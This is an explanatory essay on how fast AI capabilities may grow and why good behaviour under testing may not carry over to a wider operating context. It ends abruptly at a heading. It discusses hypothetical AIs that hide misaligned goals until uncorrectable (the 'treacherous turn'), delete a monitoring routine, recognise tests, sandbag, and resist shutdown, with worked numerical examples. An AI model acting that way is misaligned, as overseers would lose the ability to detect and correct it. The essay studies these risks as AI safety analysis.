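# Rapid AI capability gains: how predictable they are, and what they do to the context an AI system operates in

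## The claim and the terms it uses

A capability gain is an increase in what an AI system can do, whether from more computing power, better training or better tools. Writers on advanced AI have discussed how fast such gains could come since the 1960s. Their speed matters for safety because developers judge a system by watching it in a particular operating context, which consists of the tools it has, the information available to it, the people able to stop it and the things its actions can affect. A more capable system will often act in a different context from the one in which its developers came to trust it, and its good behaviour may not carry over. Writers on AI alignment call this the context change problem.

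Some people conclude that safety has to come before capability. It helps to consider the four parts of their argument separately, because each objection applies to only some of them.

1. *Growth.* The capabilities of AI systems may grow rapidly.
2. *Context.* Rapid growth changes the operating context. The system has more options and more knowledge, and less effective supervision.
3. *Evidence.* Good behaviour before the change is weak evidence about behaviour after it.
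4. *Priority.* So developers should have safety properties in place before the growth happens. A safety property is a feature meant to keep a system's behaviour acceptable, such as accepting correction or staying within its authorized task.

Priority doesn't follow from the other three. Good behaviour could be fragile and fast growth could break it, yet people might still do best to wait for the breakage and repair it. Priority also requires that repair afterwards would come too late or take too many resources. Speed matters in large part because it supports this extra premise. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if each release were a larger jump over the last, society would lose the chance to learn from the harmful effects of systems of intermediate power.

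*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning behind people's opinions about AI risk, lists several objections to the claim of rapid growth, including that progress so far is narrow and gradual, that physical constraints prevent a fast takeover, and that a self-improving AI would meet steeply increasing difficulty. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a more careful version. Intelligence helps research most when there are many hypotheses and nobody knows which are right. But that uncertainty also limits what intelligence can achieve, because someone still has to run the tests, and physical tests take time and pass through bottlenecks. The paper makes an exception for digital work, where testing can be quick, though even there the speed-up has a ceiling. The exception covers writing and testing software, which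 makes up much of AI research, so the objection is stronger against sudden mastery of biology or manufacturing than against sudden improvement in AI systems themselves.

Someone can accept Growth but deny Context. Operators decide which machines a system can reach and what permissions it holds, so perhaps they can keep its situation fixed while its abilities grow. Critics of Evidence answer that rigorous testing in a constrained environment is how engineers find out whether something is safe. The strength of that answer depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions that follow it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks good behaviour is easier to ensure the more deployment resembles the circumstances in which people observed and verified that behaviour.

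People who reject Priority often expect iteration to deal with problems as they arise. *Why They Disagree* records the arguments that builders proceed step by step, adding controls as they go, and that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. Carlsmith agrees that early misbehaviour by weak systems would be valuable evidence, but thinks it overoptimistic to count on getting it. A fix can also be superficial. If developers penalize a system for lying, training may teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected.

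Rejecting Growth doesn't dispose of the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the point in a formula. Let C_AI be the capability of AI systems and C_control the capability of the safeguards, both on one fixed scale. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever C_AI rises faster than C_control, which can happen at a crawl. The same analysis carries a caution for the other side: a widening gap need not be a large one, and it doesn't by itself show that control has become inadequate.

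### How developers build a modern system

A current AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It acquires its skills through training rather than having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as a process in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A language model is pretrained mostly to predict text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad information but is not specialised for a particular task.

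Post-training adapts a model to a particular use. Developers may train the model further on selected material, such as a large collection of radiological images, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is verifiably correct.

An AI product usually contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers also write software, known as scaffolding, that gives a model memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. Scaffolding turns the model into an agent, which can plan and carry out a task over many steps with much less human help.

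Capability can rise at any of these stages, which makes forecasting harder. Before 2025, most improvement came from larger models with more data and computing power in initial training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Scaffolding can add abilities without changing the model's weights, so a test of the bare model may be out of date by the time the product ships. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't directly advance the best models, but it gives a developer who was behind a large gain at low cost.

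### Two routes to rapid gains

Scaling means putting more computing power and data into the process just described, and using better algorithms that get more out of both. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. That is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Meanwhile, the computation a language model needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly elevenfold each year. The paper also cites a study of whether power supply, chip production, data or the minimum time of each training step would stop this growth before 2030. The study found that a training run 10,000 times the size of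 the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be possible by then. All of these figures describe inputs, and what abilities those inputs produce is a separate question.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

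Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does everything, and it includes gains that soon fizzle out as well as gains that accelerate. An intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress fit into months or less, is one possible outcome, and mathematical models can give some indication of when to expect one. In a minor example of recursive self-improvement from 2016, researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks.

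In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities by clock time. His question was how long it would take to get from a machine of human level to one that is radically superintelligent. Katja Grace, in her reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, gives his three categories:

| Takeoff | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
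| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

Bostrom's categories don't cover a takeoff of three weeks. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and didn't exclude a slow one. He reasoned that a human-level system would attract effort and investment, and would at some point reach what he called crossover, after which most of its further improvement would come from its own work.

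Grace found the case for speed weak, for two reasons that are still relevant to the debate. The first is that the feedback loop could be weak before crossover. Suppose Google makes it 10% faster to find things on the internet, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Many tools speed up their own production in this way without setting off explosive growth. The second reason is that weaker systems may already have made the easy gains Bostrom expected from a human-level system, such as those from reading the whole internet at high speed. Grace asked why its predecessors would not have read most of it already. Later history supports her on this point, since developers now routinely pretrain models on material from across the internet. Neither reason settles what happens once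 AI systems do a large share of AI research.

### Rapid, discontinuous, unpredicted, unnoticed

Bostrom's categories measure only elapsed time, but people often use "fast takeoff" to mean a break with past trends or something nobody expected. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the online discussion of AI risk, distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress because people often conflate the two. Carlsmith makes the same distinction and adds that a fast takeoff could leave many actors roughly level with one another. Four properties of a gain need separate names in the argument about safety.

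A gain is rapid if it takes little calendar time. Exponential growth can be both rapid and predictable. Bacteria that double every half hour in warm milk multiply about a millionfold in ten hours, and anyone who knows the doubling time can predict how much they will have multiplied by each hour, at least until the food runs out.

A gain is discontinuous if it lies far above what the earlier trend implied. Such a gain can still be predictable. When a bridge opens beside an old ferry, a crossing that had been getting a few seconds shorter each year drops from half an hour to three minutes, but this surprises nobody in town because they all knew the opening date. A discontinuous gain can also be slow in absolute terms. Thirty new residents a year is modest growth, but it is far above the trend for a village that had gained two a year for a century.

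It also matters whether the trend is measured against time or against inputs such as computing power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning no large jumps in capability given continuous inputs of computation and research effort. If a company buys ten times as much computing power between one model and the next, capability may jump sharply over a short time and still follow the curve that relates it to computing power.

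An unpredicted gain is one that nobody forecast, whether it is fast or slow. A school may forecast next year's average mark to within a point without knowing which pupil will suddenly understand proofs. Similarly, an AI model's average score can match the forecast even though the model can now do a task that smaller models could not do at all. If nobody had extrapolated this ability from the smaller models, it is called an emergent ability.

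The last property, going unnoticed, doesn't require suddenness either. An accountant could study Portuguese in evening classes for three years before her office finds out. With AI, both outsiders and developers can fail to notice a gain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, describes rapid progress inside laboratories that outsiders could hardly see until a company decided to deploy the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability even when looking for it.

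The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better forecasting doesn't help if everyone foresaw a gain but had no time to prepare for it, and slowing down does little about a gain that no test detected. The word "gradual" can also mislead. The forecasting review uses it to mean continuous and observable improvement, so even *AI 2027*, a scenario with very early dates for advanced AI, may count as gradual, since reaching human-level AI soon doesn't imply a jump afterwards.

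### What an operating context consists of

An operating context has four components, each of which can change through either the system's own abilities or people's decisions.

| Component | Change through the system's abilities | Change through a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Options and tools | It becomes good enough at programming to write a tool that nobody supplied | A company gives it internet access |
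| Knowledge | It works out from small details that the current task is a test | An engineer links it to a database of recent facts |
| Supervision | Its work becomes too intricate for reviewers to follow | A manager stops requiring approval for each step |
| Reach | Its advice becomes so persuasive that users act on it unchecked | A bank lets it make payments directly |

The right-hand column shows that a context can change without any capability gain. For example, giving a model internet access doesn't change its weights. Context therefore holds more widely than its wording suggests, since hurried deployment can change a model's context even when its capabilities stay the same. Deployment decisions do at least have a date and somebody responsible, and people can often reverse them.

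Changes in the middle column can go unnoticed. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor called Bob, who would like more money for himself. His employer can still hire him, because it pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. But this arrangement depends on what Bob can do. If he were a better hacker, the barrier around the account might fail without his employer knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. His options and incentives would be different even though nobody had changed the rules. This is the main difficulty for the objection that operators can hold the context fixed while abilities grow, because locks and monitoring would have to improve along with the system they constrain.

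The two columns also interact, because ability creates pressure to grant access. In another of Carlsmith's examples, scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they do intellectual work in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and winning business strategies, so when a pandemic starts or a rival firm begins to use them, it becomes very hard to keep them confined to low-stakes puzzles. Each extension of their role might look sensible on its own, justified by their good record in the laboratory. AI systems ordinarily go through a similar change when they move from testing to deployment, which tends to change several components at once. Deployment also gives the system more influence over the world, and a sufficiently sophisticated system might recognise the difference.

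## Why good behaviour may not survive a change of operating context

The claim labelled Evidence above is that good behaviour before a change of context is weak evidence about behaviour after it. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Context disaster*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives his argument in most detail. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A common proposal is to check a system's alignment by watching it while it is still too weak to resist correction, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns how much anyone can learn that way.

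Suppose someone draws 200 balls at random from a barrel and all of them are white. If the draws are independent and the barrel's contents don't change, she can use statistics to limit how wrong she is likely to be about the next ball. That limit doesn't apply to a ball from a different barrel. Similarly, a limit based on how an AI system behaves in laboratory tests no longer applies once the system has more ability and wider access.

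By itself this shows very little. Nobody can prove that electrons will have the same mass next year, and physicists are right not to worry about it. Two barrels may also be similar enough that draws from one are evidence about the other. Arbital grants both points, so the argument depends on whether there are specific reasons to expect a difference. The page asks how surprised people should be, from 1 to 10, if a system that behaved well in development later did harm. People who think alignment is difficult answer about 1.

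Testing can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with context. A hurried project may skip it. Researchers may find that no system they can build meets their original standard, and then lower the standard. The system's isolation may fail, perhaps through the people who talk to it. A system that modifies itself may lose a property it had when it was tested. A context change problem can arise without any of these faults. Even if the testers are careful and the system doesn't change, the same way of making decisions can give bad results in new circumstances.

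### Three reasons to expect a difference

Arbital introduces the reasons with a fable that it calls extremely oversimplified. Programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first the AI has few options and can only get smiles by doing its work well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and starts tickling people, and the programmers alter its goal to rule that out. Later, after reading Wikipedia, it works out that giving people heroin would make them extremely "happy" as its goal defines the word. It remembers the tickling and predicts that the programmers would alter its goal again. So it gives no one heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until the programmers can no longer stop it.

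The tickling is a case of *more options, more problems*. The option that best satisfies a goal can be good when the range of options is narrow and terrible when it is wider. Training may have shaped the goal to fit only the situations that came up in training. Patches are another cause, since a patch may block one expression of a tendency and leave the tendency in place. Arbital also lists Goodhart's curse as a cause. When a measurable goal stands in for what people value, picking the highest scores also picks the cases where the score most overstates the value, and this gets worse as the range widens. An employer who hires the top scorer of five applicants on a fallible test probably gets a good worker. With fifty thousand applicants, the top scorer is much more likely to be someone who had seen the answers.

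Safety properties can fail in the same way. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and reports to them. The code works throughout development, when the AI doesn't consider deleting it. A more advanced version of the AI then works out that the code can only get in the way of its current goal, and deletes it.

The heroin episode is a *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's term for a system cooperating while it is weak and stopping once nobody can prevent it from pursuing its own goals. For this to happen, the system's goals must differ from its programmers' goals, and the system must realise this before they do. Bostrom expected such a system to become more cooperative as it got smarter, until it turned. If he is right, steadily improving behaviour doesn't help distinguish such a system from a safe one.

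Arbital's remaining category is *revving into the red*, in which extra computing power leads the system to reason in a way it never has before. For example, an AI might weigh each possible outcome by multiplying its size by its probability, with no upper limit on size. In development it considers only ordinary possibilities and acts sensibly. With more computing power it starts to consider bizarre ones. A one-in-a-trillion chance of helping 10³⁰ people works out to 10¹⁸ people in expectation, a billion times as many as a certain way of helping a billion, so extremely unlikely outcomes come to determine its decisions. This is the weakest of the three categories as an account of present-day AI. In most of Arbital's examples, programmers have written an explicit decision rule, whereas developers now train neural networks and often don't know what rule, if any, a network follows.

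### The same goal over a wider set of options

Arbital gives a semi-formal version. Let V measure how good an outcome is by human values, with zero set at the result of never running the AI. Let U be the goal the AI pursues. Π₁ is the set of policies it can devise and carry out at an early time t, and Π₂ is the wider set open to it at a later time u. At each time the AI adopts the policy with the highest expected U:

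π₁ = the policy in Π₁ with the highest E_t[U]

π₂ = the policy in Π₂ with the highest E_u[U]

E_t and E_u are the AI's expectations at times t and u. In both cases Arbital formalizes, people expect π₁ to turn out well, but π₂ turns out badly. The cases differ in what the AI foresees at the start.

| | People's forecast of V under π₁ | The AI's forecast of V under π₁ | The AI's later forecast of V under π₂ |
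|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | Above 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Treacherous turn | Above 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

When an AI's behaviour goes bad because it has gained more options, the AI and its programmers agreed beforehand that things were going well, and both were right about the policy it was following at that stage. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows beforehand that its policy will lead to an outcome people wouldn't want.

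A small example shows how the maximum moves. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Policy | When available | U (smiles) | V (human values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Early and later | 0 | 0 |
| Tell users jokes | Early and later | 20 | +10 |
| Do the assigned work well | Early and later | 50 | +40 |
| Cure a common disease | Later only | 400 | +500 |
| Give people heroin | Later only | 900 | −700 |
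| Fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces | Later only | 1,000,000 | −10,000 |

U and V rank the three early policies the same way. The AI does its assigned work, which is also what people would choose for it, so watching it choose among these three would not reveal that it is counting smiles. Once all six policies are available, it picks the one that is worst for people, even though the new options include the cure, which is much better for them than any of the early policies.

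If the programmers see the danger and forbid the smiling faces, the AI chooses heroin. If they forbid heroin too, it cures the disease, but only because the table lists so few options. A realistic set would include many options similar to heroin, and the programmers would have to think of each one before the AI did.

A treacherous turn needs a second period. Suppose a little heroin becomes available early, while the programmers can still intervene. If the AI uses it, it gets 60 smiles in the first period instead of 50. The programmers then correct its goal, and honest work brings 50 more in the second period, making 110 altogether. If it waits, it gets 50 now and, provided it reaches the second period uncorrected, 900 later. With a probability p of getting that far, and honest work otherwise, its expected total is

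50 + 900p + 50(1 − p) = 100 + 850p,

which exceeds 110 as soon as p is above about 1.2%. People who watch the first period see behaviour worth +40 and expect more of the same. If the plan succeeds, the AI expects +40 followed by −700. Arbital has a refined version of the inequalities for this pattern, in which V is positive up to time u and negative over the whole future.

The sums also show that a treacherous turn requires an AI that cares about the total number of smiles over time and can predict how its programmers will react. An AI that counted only the current period's smiles would choose the 60 smiles now and reveal its goal instead of waiting.

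### Can testing ever reassure?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) uses the term "safety test objection" for the argument that rigorous testing would show whether a system is safe. He describes the argument as ordinary induction: if a system seems benevolent over many realistic trials, it probably is. He doesn't think Bostrom can accept this inference, since a system planning a treacherous turn would pass the same trials.

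Yudkowsky defends Bostrom's position with an example, which Arbital quotes. On Wednesday a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. You can't settle your doubts on Tuesday by repeatedly asking him for five-dollar bills, because an altruist would hand them over and so would a con man planning Wednesday's theft. Evidence should change your mind only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The stranger is about equally likely to give you the bills in either case, so the Bayesian likelihood ratio is close to 1:1 and your doubts should not change.

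Testing is still useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gives a new system a 70% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance of being unsafe and able to hide it. A long run of clean tests rules out the second possibility. The chance that the system is safe rises to 70/80, or 87.5%, and more tests can't raise it further. A colleague who began with a 79.9% chance that the system is safe and a 0.1% chance of successful concealment ends at about 99.9%. The con-man example gives neither of them a reason to change their starting figures. Yudkowsky therefore still needs a separate argument that hidden bad goals are likely, and much of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether they are.

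Danaher objects that, if Bostrom is right, it seems no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a future treacherous turn. He compares Bostrom's position with sceptical theism, a reply to the argument that pointless suffering counts against the existence of God. Sceptical theists answer that suffering which looks pointless may serve some good beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that it is pointless. In both debates, Danaher says, one side appeals to a mind far more capable than ours to block an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. He considers whether Bostrom meant something milder and would be satisfied by enough good behaviour, but finds little sign of it. Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and adds that an AI might hide some of its abilities, or even encourage its own destruction if it expected the engineers to build a successor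 with similar goals. Danaher, a sympathetic critic, concludes that the comparison could count as a refutation of Bostrom's position or as a further reason to be worried, depending on how one views the scepticism.

Arbital answers that the two inferences differ in how natural they are. Before you invest ten million dollars with someone, a friend may remind you that con artists exist and would take care to have a warm handshake. Anyone can predict the handshake in advance by asking what a con artist would do, but nobody who started from the idea of a benevolent creator would have predicted smallpox. So Arbital seems right that being wary of the handshake doesn't commit you to doubting everything. But Danaher is right about the narrower point that good behaviour in tests can't rule out a system that is able to fake it.

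Yudkowsky's claim covers only the short-term consequences of outward behaviour, so it doesn't rule out other evidence. He allows that people could monitor an AI's thought processes and keep a record it can't erase, to catch its first intention to hide something before it has learned to hide that intention. Engineers might also find an internal property that lets them infer that later behaviour will be good.

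Two further kinds of evidence seem compatible with Yudkowsky's con-man example, although he doesn't list them there. First, a system too weak to predict its testers' reactions can't be faking good behaviour for them, so its conduct is informative about its goals at that stage, though it may still go wrong when it has more options. Second, a test reveals more if the system mistakes it for the real opportunity. A con man who believed on Tuesday that the billion was already within reach might well reveal his intentions. Making such a test convincing is difficult, and models have become better at recognising tests.

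### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that some team will eventually build a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects that its alignment will not extend with them. He calls this the sharp left turn, and summarizes the idea behind it as capabilities generalizing further than alignment.

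He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept being shut down. It also learns not to strip-mine in *Minecraft* and answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking carries over to the wider world because it is useful everywhere, but its willingness to be shut down doesn't, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI is still running.

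Competence may carry over to a new context when good behaviour does not, because training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. They lead to wrong predictions, and training fixes whatever produced them. Training does not correct a goal that fits every training case but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Soares pictures general competence as a well that many kinds of training slide into. In this picture, the system could use that competence for many ends, and no second well draws it towards what people want.

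In a follow-up essay, Soares answers an objection that he attributes to a critic, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting the critic. The objection is that every step of training rewards the system for bringing about something people value, so each step should teach it a little about what to aim for as well as how to get it. Soares replies that many gains won't come from training, just as most of what modern people can do is stored in textbooks and culture and very little of it in their genes. If an AI gains most of its abilities in a similar way, training may no longer be able to correct what it does with them, at least not easily or quickly. He expects tools for reading a model's internal concepts to fail at about the same time, because the system will have invented concepts the tools weren't built for. That would also remove much of the evidence Yudkowsky's reply leaves open.

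The strength of the critic's point depends on where the gains come from. It has force when a developer improves a model by training it further, because the developer can work on goals and abilities together. So far people have also supplied most of the tools and extra computation that add ability after training, and they can test the result. Soares's argument requires a system that adds to its own abilities without their help. He says that recursive self-improvement is only one way this could happen. Humans, for example, outstripped the other animals without redesigning their own brains, though the analogy with human evolution is contested. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) summarizes the case of one critic, Quintin Pope, who denies that AI training resembles evolution in the respect that matters.

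The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence either way. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his view. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he doesn't say which thresholds.

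### Does alignment generalize further?

Beren Millidge and Pope argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary of their case, knowing what people want is usually much easier than working out how to achieve it. For example, nearly everyone has a firm opinion about whether a super-plague should happen, even though hardly anyone knows how to make one. An AI that learned such preferences from human feedback could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. If it was unsure, it could ask someone or choose the cautious course. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that language models learn from millions of anecdotes, court decisions and thousands of philosophy books, which describe human wishes in far more detail than anything evolution gave our ancestors.

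An AI can know what people want without being motivated to do it. The smile-seeking AI knew that its programmers would object to heroin, and it used that knowledge to hide from them. Millidge and Pope's argument therefore requires the feedback to shape the AI's motives as well as its knowledge. Byrnes traces the disagreement to these motives. One side assumes a robust motive to be helpful or obedient, and argues that it can guide action in many kinds of new situations. The other side doubts that the motive is robust.

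The two sides also picture different ways of working, and Byrnes thinks this explains part of their disagreement. He describes discovery as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that ran the whole loop itself would keep finding options its designers had never considered, and so would change its own operating context as it worked.

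If people do the selecting and building, they can say what they want each time something new turns up. Most people used AI models this way when Byrnes wrote his review, and he thinks this explains much of the optimism. If the AI runs the loop by itself for a long time, its motives have to survive many changes that nobody has reviewed. So a model could behave well as an assistant to a programmer who reads every edit, but go wrong when its owners leave it to run a company for a year.

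Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models didn't run the loop on their own to any significant degree, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date. The claim has to be checked again for each new generation of systems. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that people would stay involved at every step. Some researchers hope that AI will make alignment research ten times as productive, or replace human researchers. Byrnes doubts that AI could do this without running the loop autonomously, and by then the problem these researchers wanted help with would already have arrived.

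He is less sure that autonomy would ruin a good motive. An AI working on protein folding might apply its inventiveness only to proteins, and not to finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. He considers such a system neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how developers had trained it. He doesn't expect tests before deployment to give high confidence, because an AI that keeps learning may change its values as a person does over decades. He thinks supervision during operation makes a bigger difference, since people could then correct the system as it changed, but overall he leans towards pessimism.

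### What the argument does and doesn't need

The context change argument applies to gradual capability gains as well as sudden ones. Arbital's inequalities don't specify how much time passes between t and u, or whether the new options arrive together or one by one. Soares describes a sudden leap, but Byrnes expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste the time. The problem arises whenever a system's options change faster than evaluators can check its behaviour. If a thorough evaluation takes six months and the options change substantially every two months, the system will have changed three times by the time the evaluators report. They could keep up if the options changed every two years.

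Small steps strengthen the optimists' case. The commenter on Byrnes's review argues that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and he would be surprised by a sharp turn without warning. This is a good reply to the problem of more options. The tickling incident was such a warning, and the programmers noticed it, but their patch left the underlying goal in place.

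Slower progress is less effective against a treacherous turn, where a lot depends on which ability the AI gains first. If it can get heroin before it understands its programmers, it will use the heroin and they will find out. If it understands them first, it will hold back, and slower progress won't by itself produce a warning. The AI also learned from the tickling incident what its programmers do when they notice something wrong.

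The argument relies more heavily on Arbital's assumption that the AI behaves coherently enough for people to describe it as having one consistent goal, U. In the formal version, the AI chooses whatever maximizes U, which is why it ends up at the bottom of the invented table. A system that accepted any policy worth at least 50 smiles might carry on with its assigned work. So might one made up of many separate habits, each triggered by a familiar kind of situation. Neither is guaranteed to be safe. Habits formed in one set of circumstances can misfire in another, as when a driver reaches for the wrong side of a hired car. But such failures would tend to be clumsy and varied, and people would be more likely to notice them than to notice a deliberate search for the most extreme option.

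The parts of the argument require different amounts of coherence in the AI. The point about barrels requires none, since it applies to any system whose circumstances change. Goodhart's curse requires strong selection for high scores, and gets worse as selection strengthens. A treacherous turn requires the most coherence, because the AI must keep one goal over a long period, understand its situation, and give up something now to get more later. The con-man example requires all of this too, so if a system has no such goal, its good behaviour in tests is better evidence than Yudkowsky's 1:1 ratio suggests.

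Perfect coherence isn't necessary, though. Soares concedes that humans are far from ideal reasoners, and they still outperform chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks. They can also deceive one another for years while being inconsistent about nearly everything else. A con man can defraud people even if he gambles away some of what he steals and changes his mind every week about what to do with the rest.

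## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Whether evaluators can keep up with a system depends on how quickly its options change. That pace could keep rising if AI systems did most AI research, because each generation would help build the next one sooner. Economists and AI researchers have built models to work out when that would happen. Many of these models adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies.

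In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would speed up or fade if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

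### The growth equation

In their notation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. It might measure, for example, how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them adds only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
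- β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new improvements as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the speed of improvement in proportion to the level already reached:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, because they have used up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

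Full automation changes E, because better software now supplies more research labour. The model makes the two proportional, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the last equation gives

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, improvements add to the research workforce faster than they use up ideas, and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth fades. If they are equal, it stays exponential. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but his threshold comes to the same thing.)

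E = kA follows from simple arithmetic when an improvement reduces the computing power an AI system needs to run. If the system needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But an improvement in training may give a company better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one replaces. Chan and colleagues assume that the value rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

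Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the workforce would be at the start. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. The estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's systems do.

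### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6.

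For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A six-month evaluation that began in month 11 would end after the software had doubled more than five times.

The result depends heavily on r. In the table below, only the second column follows Chan and colleagues. The other two come from a new calculation that keeps β and the first doubling the same but lowers λ to 1.01 and then to 0.80.

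| Doubling | Months, r = 1.39 | Months, r = 1 | Months, r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Sixth | 1.1 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 78 |

When r is 0.79, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last, and after nine doublings the growth rate has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. Even so, the software becomes 512 times better in six and a half years, so progress can stay fast by ordinary standards for years while it slows.

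The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be about 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### How well is r known?

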